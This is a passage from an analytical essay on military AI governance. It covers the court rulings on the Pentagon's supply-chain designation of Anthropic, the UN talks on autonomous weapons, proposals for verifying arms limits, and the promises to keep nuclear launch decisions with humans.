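Lin had suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled against them. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. To prove that, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to establish the motive. Hegseth had condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation. Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

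The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same steps even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, given the company a top-secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

She also found the security reasons implausible. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

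Several other failings counted against the Pentagon:

- It gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to reply before acting.
- It never explained why milder measures would not do.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company, though the rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.
- Its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

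Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary and does not apply to openly insisting on contract terms.

Lin ruled partly against Anthropic, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a company that refuses to allow some military uses of its technology, but it does not require anyone to observe the company's limits.

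### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. The United States had attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement.

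On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Much of the case depended on the verb "manipulate" in the 2018 act. The majority took it to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. On that reading, the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so training Claude to decline some tasks counts as manipulating the product.

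Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given less weight to one such case, at a public health agency, because the agency used the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

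The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the terms near it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

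The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower. The courts disagreed about motive, perhaps partly because they were judging different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from a company, but not why Hegseth tried to stop thousands of other firms from dealing with it.

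Henderson's argument about the 2018 act is stronger. Almost every software company restricts how customers may use its product and changes the product through updates. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude nearly any of them, and the listed acts of sabotage would add little to the definition. The majority's worry about a model that shuts down during an operation is serious, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying a different model.

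Both sides also relied on the unpredictability of AI. At the hearing in May, Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In San Francisco the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than similar models. The unpredictability argument therefore applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic, and it supports Anthropic's view that none of these models is ready to choose whom to kill.

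On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less protection than the law gives alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

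### The problem of the replaceable supplier

Whichever side wins in court, Anthropic's refusal may have little effect on what the armed forces build, because another company may take the work. If *n* companies can do a job and each independently refuses it with the same probability *r*, the Pentagon goes without only if all of them refuse, which happens with probability *rⁿ*.

| Companies able to do the work | Each refuses half the time | Each refuses nine times in ten |
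|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% |

Four companies received the Pentagon's large AI contracts in 2025. If each had a 90 percent chance of refusing the Pentagon's terms, independently of the others, the Pentagon would still find a supplier about a third of the time. The actual chance is higher because the companies' decisions affect one another. When one company leaves, the work becomes more valuable to the others, and when the government punishes the company that left, the others have another reason to agree.

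A company's refusal to supply the military has more effect when there are few other suppliers. When the two chemical companies refused to supply the US Army's nerve-gas programme in 1990, the Army had few other places to buy the ingredient. That June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons, so it is not known how long the refusal would have lasted.

AI models are not perfect substitutes for one another either. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designations, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by Lin. Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. A supplier that offers something its rivals lack has bargaining power, but only until they catch up.

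Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to begin removing software it valued, and the public quarrel probably helped to produce OpenAI's extra clause on surveillance. But nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, so it is hard to name a weapon that the refusal stopped or delayed. Google's earlier withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop the Pentagon from building that system.

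The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue grew in the spring of 2026, according to reports cited by government lawyers. Lin had already blocked the broadest measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what the full punishment would have done. But it does suggest that a company with mostly civilian customers can afford to give up military work, as the chemical makers could.

Military-industrial pressure explains only part of the dispute. Contracts gave Anthropic and its rivals the same reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic refused and later told the court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A sense of vocation, which Herbert York thought drove people to build weapons, seems here to have led a company to turn work down. Fear of falling behind China, and then the war with Iran, made the Pentagon impatient.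 But the Pentagon denied wanting either of the prohibited uses, so the best explanation for its conduct is that it wanted control over its suppliers.

### What a law binding every supplier would change

A law limiting military uses of AI would require all four AI companies to refuse the same requests, so none could gain an advantage by agreeing to what the others refused. The nuclear exporters' guidelines had much the same effect on reactor sales.

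A statute would also answer the Pentagon's best argument, because elected legislators would set the limit. Hegseth's clause permits "any lawful use", so it would permit less as soon as Congress made a use unlawful. One statute could therefore change the terms for every supplier at once, without any company having to object.

Such a law should bind the Pentagon as well as the companies. If it covered only companies, the armed forces could train their own model or download a publicly released one. The law would also need a way to verify compliance. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but Congress can demand records and send auditors.

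Congress has so far considered a weaker limit on weapons than Anthropic's, since the Senate committee's draft would regulate lethal autonomous weapons rather than prohibit them. An American law would also not bind Chinese companies or the Chinese army, so the fear of a rival would remain.

Congress could instead amend the 2018 act to cover only suppliers who mean harm, as Henderson thought it already did. Companies could then refuse a contract term without risking the rest of their business, but the Pentagon could still give the work to a competitor the same day.

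## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike an American statute, a treaty could bind China as well as the United States. Member governments of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

The CCW dates from 1980. Its main text contains almost no limits on weapons, which are in five attached agreements called protocols. A country that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. They cover:

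- fragments that do not show up on X-rays;
- mines and booby traps;
- incendiary weapons;
- blinding lasers;
- unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war.

The newest of these dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter and favours a treaty, points out that the convention decides by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto.

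With 128 members, even unlikely objections add up. If each member had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, it would pass with probability

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

Because the CCW works by consensus, a single government can block a proposal, whereas AI companies can deny the Pentagon a model only if all of them refuse to supply one. The consensus rule is meant to keep the main military powers in the talks, since they would have less reason to attend if other countries could outvote them.

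### The ban on blinding lasers

The protocol on lasers is the convention's one clear success at stopping a weapon before armies used it widely. Members adopted it in October 1995. It prohibits them from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring such lasers to anyone.

Some arms makers did stand to gain from blinding lasers. Lockheed Sanders was developing a rifle-mounted laser for the US Army, and the Chinese state arms maker Norinco was advertising one that could injure eyes a few kilometres away. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon the same month that members adopted the ban. Production of the Chinese one reportedly stopped a few years later.

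In Lamberth and Scharre's terms, blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful. The armed services could already shoot any soldier they could blind, so they gave up little when the weapon was banned. They kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and arms makers kept that business, because the protocol excludes blindness that a lawful laser causes by accident. The Red Cross had campaigned since 1989 on how it would feel to lose one's sight for life, and commanders knew that their own troops' eyes were equally vulnerable.

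The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and whether a laser is banned depends on what its designers intended, which outsiders cannot easily check. Countries have followed the protocol anyway. This suggests that a ban can work without verification when hardly anyone wants to break it, but autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers were.

### From the 2013 mandate to the draft text

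In November 2013 the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following spring. They set up a formal group of government experts three years later. In 2019 they endorsed its eleven guiding principles, which include these:

- The law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
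- States should review new weapons for legality.
- Any measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

No government had to change a weapons programme to comply with these principles. A majority wanted to begin treaty negotiations at the next Review Conference, in 2021, but opponents included Russia, the United States and India. In 2023 members agreed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

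The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then produced a draft that he revised after each round of talks. It defined the weapons roughly as the Pentagon does and divided them into two tiers. States would prohibit any weapon that nobody can use in line with the law of war, such as one whose effects its user cannot limit. They would regulate the rest by limiting the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, and by requiring enough human judgment and control to keep it lawful.

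The Red Cross wants a stricter version, which would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Some invented drones show the difference:

| Drone | Two-tier draft | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks anything that moves, with no limit of area or time | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Attacks one model of tank, within a set area and time | Allowed under conditions | Allowed under conditions, away from civilians |
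| Attacks people whom it identifies as enemy soldiers | Allowed if it can comply with the law of war | Prohibited |

Nearly 130 countries agreed on a version of the text on 5 September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The Washington Post*, reports that they removed:

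- a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- a requirement to take ethics into account;
- a human review of targets that AI has identified, before any attack.

Human Rights Watch found other deletions, including references to designing and developing the weapons and to tracing how a system reached its decision. Under the final text, human control and judgment are still necessary to comply with the law.

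Removing design and development from the rules matters most to arms makers. A rule that covers only the use of a weapon lets companies keep building and selling it, and armies could then have large stocks ready if they were tempted to ignore the rule during a war.

The human review would have needed fewer people than its removal might suggest. According to the same newspaper, American forces found nearly 1,000 targets with the help of an Anthropic chatbot on the first day of the war with Iran. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or seven people on duty around the clock for a day. A careful check might take an hour, which would require about 42 people. A large air force could provide that many, though some targets would move before anyone had finished checking them.

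### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, finishing with a draft protocol, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule ending in 2028.

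Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that Jurist, a legal news service, describes as "supporting or open to" negotiating a legally binding instrument. The group's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates that support.

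The proposal then lost its main terms one by one, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
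| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which nobody could explain |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept it. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The members will decide whether it is binding only after that, and each will have a veto over that decision too.

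The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The change from the 2023 mandate is small but real. The experts may now draft a whole instrument, whereas before they could only formulate elements of one. But opponents could later take back anything they conceded.

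### What the main governments say they want

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It has argued since at least 2018 that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, which may be true of some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a hospital and turn away. This argument is hard to reconcile with the changes of September 2026, because a government that values accuracy should be able to accept a requirement of reliability. American lawyers could reply that "predictable" has no agreed threshold and that a strict reading might prohibit software that performs better than a tired soldier, but negotiators could have addressed that objection by defining the word.

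According to Jurist, Russia argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also considers existing law sufficient and has pointed to possible humanitarian benefits.

India calls a treaty premature and wants discussions to stay within the CCW, where the main military powers are present. It has also warned against stigmatising a technology with civilian uses. China says it would support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe, but it defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that such a treaty would prohibit little.

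The treaty's supporters answer that lawmakers wrote the existing law for human decisions. It requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. Supporters doubt that software can make the second judgment, and they do not know whom a court should punish if the software gets either one wrong. The Red Cross adds a moral objection that better software would not remove. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in August of "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). They first asked for a treaty in 2023 and set 2026 as the deadline.

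No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the four. On 29 October 2026 one of its committees voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Such resolutions have no legal force, but the votes show that few governments openly oppose negotiating. They also show that countries can change position in either direction. The United States had voted in favour in 2023, while India, which voted against that year, was not among the five in 2026.

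### Declarations, summits and the Manchester Compact

The United States issued its own guideline in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems for well-defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia, China and India had not.

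The declaration resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the United States could endorse it without changing much. It might help allies without such a policy write one. Unlike the nuclear exporters' guidelines, it doesn't list goods that members should withhold or give them a way to check whether others comply.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit produced a statement without legal force:

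| Summit | Governments that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

Russia signed none of the summit documents. Israel attended the first summit but did not sign. At the third, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind its adversaries. The two-state game has the same structure. The summits did not change the payoffs, because a government that signed learned nothing about what its rivals were building.

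Support for the guidelines shrank as the technology became more useful. Both leading AI powers refused to sign in 2026, even though signing would have committed them to little. Their refusal is evidence against the view that states will accept non-binding rules where they reject binding ones. The Trump administration's distrust of international AI rules in general also played a part.

Britain is preparing another set of principles. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, according to "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham hopes to win agreement on it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States,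 China, Russia and India.

The compact concerns AI in general, so its effect on weapons depends on whether governments apply it to their armed forces. They can easily exclude military uses, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Independent checks would be new in this field, and military secrecy makes them the part governments are most likely to drop.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, because someone could turn a permitted tank-hunting drone into a restricted weapon by changing a software setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with nuclear inspection, which relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.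 No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a trained model, but experts do not yet accept the results as conclusive.

One proposal is to check how an attack happened instead of what the weapon could do. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep tamper-proof records of each use of force, and it could work as follows:

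1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. The army keeps the record secret but sends the hash to an international body.
4. If another state later challenges a strike, the army shows inspectors the record, and they check that it produces the same code.

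The army would reveal nothing before an attack, which reduces the danger that evidence of compliance will help an enemy. The other side would also know which strikes to ask about, since it suffered them. Suppose that an army carries out 1,000 drone strikes, 50 of them without an operator, and that its enemy challenges 30 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one strike with no proper record is

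1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

That is well above the detection rate of 1/3 that made cheating unprofitable in the two-state example without private gains. But the method would require an army to open its records to inspectors during or soon after a war. Software could also forge an operator's approval at the moment of the strike, and the hash would then certify the forged record. Even an accurate record would show only that a person pressed a button, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would pass inspection.

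Another idea is to monitor the advanced chips that companies need to train the largest models. Chip plants and data centres are large and few, so a treaty body could count the chips and ask what their owners use them for. This might help enforce a limit on the most capable general models, but it would do little about attack drones, because the software that recognises a tank can run on a cheap chip inside the drone.

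Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They think it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, when it is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold the United States to its word, and they recommend denying China chips and other inputs instead. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section in which the category argument appears, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

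Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can cap "AI" as the SALT negotiators capped missile silos. Their objection is weaker against a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrict certain attacks but not civilian uses of AI such as drafting legal briefs. People can count drones, unlike models, even if the drones' settings are hard to inspect. Their own remedy also requires tracking chips, and they concede that smugglers and cloud services already get around the export controls. If governments can improve those controls, they can probably monitor chips under an agreement as well.

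Many rules of war, such as the bans on attacking hospitals and killing prisoners, have never had inspectors. Armies learn of violations from survivors, journalists and captured documents. Most supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty want one that also works without inspectors. It could shape training, purchasing and prosecutions at home. But it would give generals no way to know whether the enemy's drones will follow the rules, so it would do little for a state that builds such weapons mainly out of fear.

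### Arms makers or the battlefield

News reports tend to link opposition to the treaty with the arms trade. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel". The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant countries as those that have the technology. These descriptions suggest different causes, since a country may protect a technology to benefit its companies or because its army needs it.

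Arms production alone does not reliably predict a country's position on regulating autonomous weapons. France and Germany are among the world's largest arms exporters, and both have backed the two-tier approach. Brazil and Belgium also have well-known arms makers, yet they helped lead the campaign for a treaty. North Korea, which has no private arms companies, voted against negotiations.

Companies have an interest in the talks. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI firms, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, and already sell software that assigns tasks to drones. But Løvold's account of the final night names governments and no arms maker, even though Løvold had strong reason to expose corporate lobbying. This is only weak evidence against corporate influence on the talks, because companies would lobby in Washington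 or Moscow long before delegates reached Geneva.

The war in Ukraine explains better than lobbying does why armies now value autonomy so much. Both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer their drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software able to finish an attack without the link raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of 1.3 drones for each hit instead of about seven.

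Most of these drones still pursue a target that a person has chosen, so the two-tier draft would allow them. But their success makes it attractive to let drones choose targets themselves, which may require only new software.

Russia and the United States resisted a treaty for years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the war cannot explain how their opposition began. Both were already investing in military AI and watching each other and China do the same. Fear of falling behind could explain their position then, but so could the hopes of their weapons builders, and the evidence from that period does not distinguish well between the two. Since 2022, battlefield experience has strengthened the case for fear as the explanation. The United States also changed its vote at the United Nations after a change of president, not a change in the arms industry, though the Biden administration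 had already opposed a binding treaty.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem must now work outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban on mines designed to be set off by a person. They negotiated under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. By comparison, the CCW has taken 13 years to get from its first mandate on autonomous weapons to permission to begin drafting.

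More than 160 countries joined the mine ban. They destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join. American forces still largely stopped using such mines, though the United States had banned their export in 1992, before the treaty. In 2024 it supplied some to Ukraine.

Several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

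Fear of Russia explains these withdrawals far better than the interests of mine makers. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Companies in the region prepared to make mines only after their governments had decided to leave.

The version of the two-state game without trust shows why a ban is fragile when a rival has not joined it. If the chance *q* that the other side holds back is zero, restraint is worth only *p*, the probability of noticing the rival's weapons in time, while building is worth 1, so even near-perfect detection cannot make restraint the better choice. New Zealand has no such rival nearby and gives up little by keeping its promise.

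A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would therefore bind mostly states that were unlikely to build the worst ones, but it could still affect non-members. If it banned sales as well as use, companies would lose member states as customers, and banks might avoid financing the industry, as some did with landmines. Non-members might also come under pressure to explain attacks that most of the world considered illegal. Deciding the treaty's text by vote would prevent two delegations from deleting provisions they opposed.

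In one respect, autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines were. By 1997 many officers had concluded that landmines were of limited use and endangered their own troops, but drones are becoming more valuable every year. In Ukraine they are used against soldiers on foot as well as tanks, so even the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would require a frontline state to give up a weapon it might want badly. Finland or Poland could more easily comply with a ban on weapons that nobody can confine to a set area and time, because their commanders would not want those near their troops.

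## Rules that keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans

Russia and the United States resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons until the end of the Geneva talks, but both say that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan say the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts these seven among the nine nuclear-armed states. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

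### From a warning to a launch order

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear attack. If enemy missiles seem to be on the way, the president may want to launch American ones before the enemy destroys them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time for checking the warning and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and at under ten for manoeuvring missiles that sensors detect late. AI could enter at five stages:

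| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track the missiles | Tell launches from sunlight, fires and test flights |
| Analysis | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Estimate its size and likely targets |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president | Draft and rank the options |
| Targeting | Planners assign warheads to targets | Revise plans as mobile launchers move |
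| Release | Crews check the order and launch | Send or carry out the order |

American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and the United States is modernising them along with the rest of its nuclear command network, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Using AI at the first four stages could change what a president believes and which choices the president considers, without the AI making the decision itself.

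### Perimeter and Petrov

Soviet leaders came closer than anyone else is known to have come to automating a launch. In the early 1980s they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and which Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand". Former Soviet officers have described its design roughly as follows:

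1. During a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for light, tremors and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors registered an attack and the links to the high command had gone dead, a few officers in a deep bunker received authority to launch.
4. If they used it, rockets carrying radio transmitters would fly over the country and send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

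The designers considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership rejected it. Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was real. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radars had detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov's job was to report attacks, not to launch missiles, so nobody knows whether a different report would have started a war.

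Some invented numbers show why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any ordinary day is one in a million. A warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about

0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%.

| | One false alarm in 1,000 days | One false alarm in 10,000 days |
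|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, attack chance 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe crisis, attack chance 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |

AI that cut false alarms to a tenth would therefore help a great deal in a crisis. On ordinary days, 99 alarms in 100 would still be false, but officers would see an alarm only once every 27 years and would have little practice in doubting one. The system's performance would also be hard to predict. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on, and Macartney (2023) warns in *With AI, regulations must come before benefits* that it might misread satellite images in fog or rain.

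### What governments have promised

Most of the promises to keep the launch decision with humans appear in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen the target and authorised the strike. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the strike.

| Date | Who | Key words | Legal force |
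|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | None; a joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None; each government's summary of a meeting |
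| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | A statute, but worded as a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | None; a resolution |
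| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | None; a national report |

The United States had publicly asked China and Russia earlier in 2024 to state that humans would make the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that Biden's statement with Xi was the first the two countries had made on the subject, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Trump administration kept the American promise, saying in May 2026 that the United States would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

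These promises cover different stages of a nuclear launch. The 2022 text includes "informing" a decision, so it covers analysis and advice. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision, and Congress mentioned only its execution. China's arms control paper of November 2025 is broader but vaguer. It states that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must stay under human control. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the term has no clear legal definition.

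Governments have also avoided firmer commitments. In 2023 Congress considered a bill to prohibit the use of AI in launch decisions, but in 2024 it enacted only section 1638. The first draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included the nuclear promise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, but the version that other governments endorsed later in 2023 omitted it.

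The General Assembly adopted its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* notes, although most of them had already promised something similar. The resolution went further than those promises by covering entire command systems and urging governments to publish how they would put human control into practice. It also described human control as an interim measure until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, a goal these states objected to for other reasons.

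### A human who only approves

Software could report 200 incoming missiles with 97% confidence and offer a president three responses, all nuclear. If the president has five minutes to choose and picks one, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the wording Biden and Xi used. It may also satisfy the 2022 text, since officers watched the screens and were therefore "involved".

Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that such menus will omit the more creative ways out of a crisis. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information. AI could also help start a nuclear war from outside the launch chain. A conventional drone that chose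 its own target might hit an enemy's nuclear command post, and the promises to keep launch decisions with people would not prevent this.

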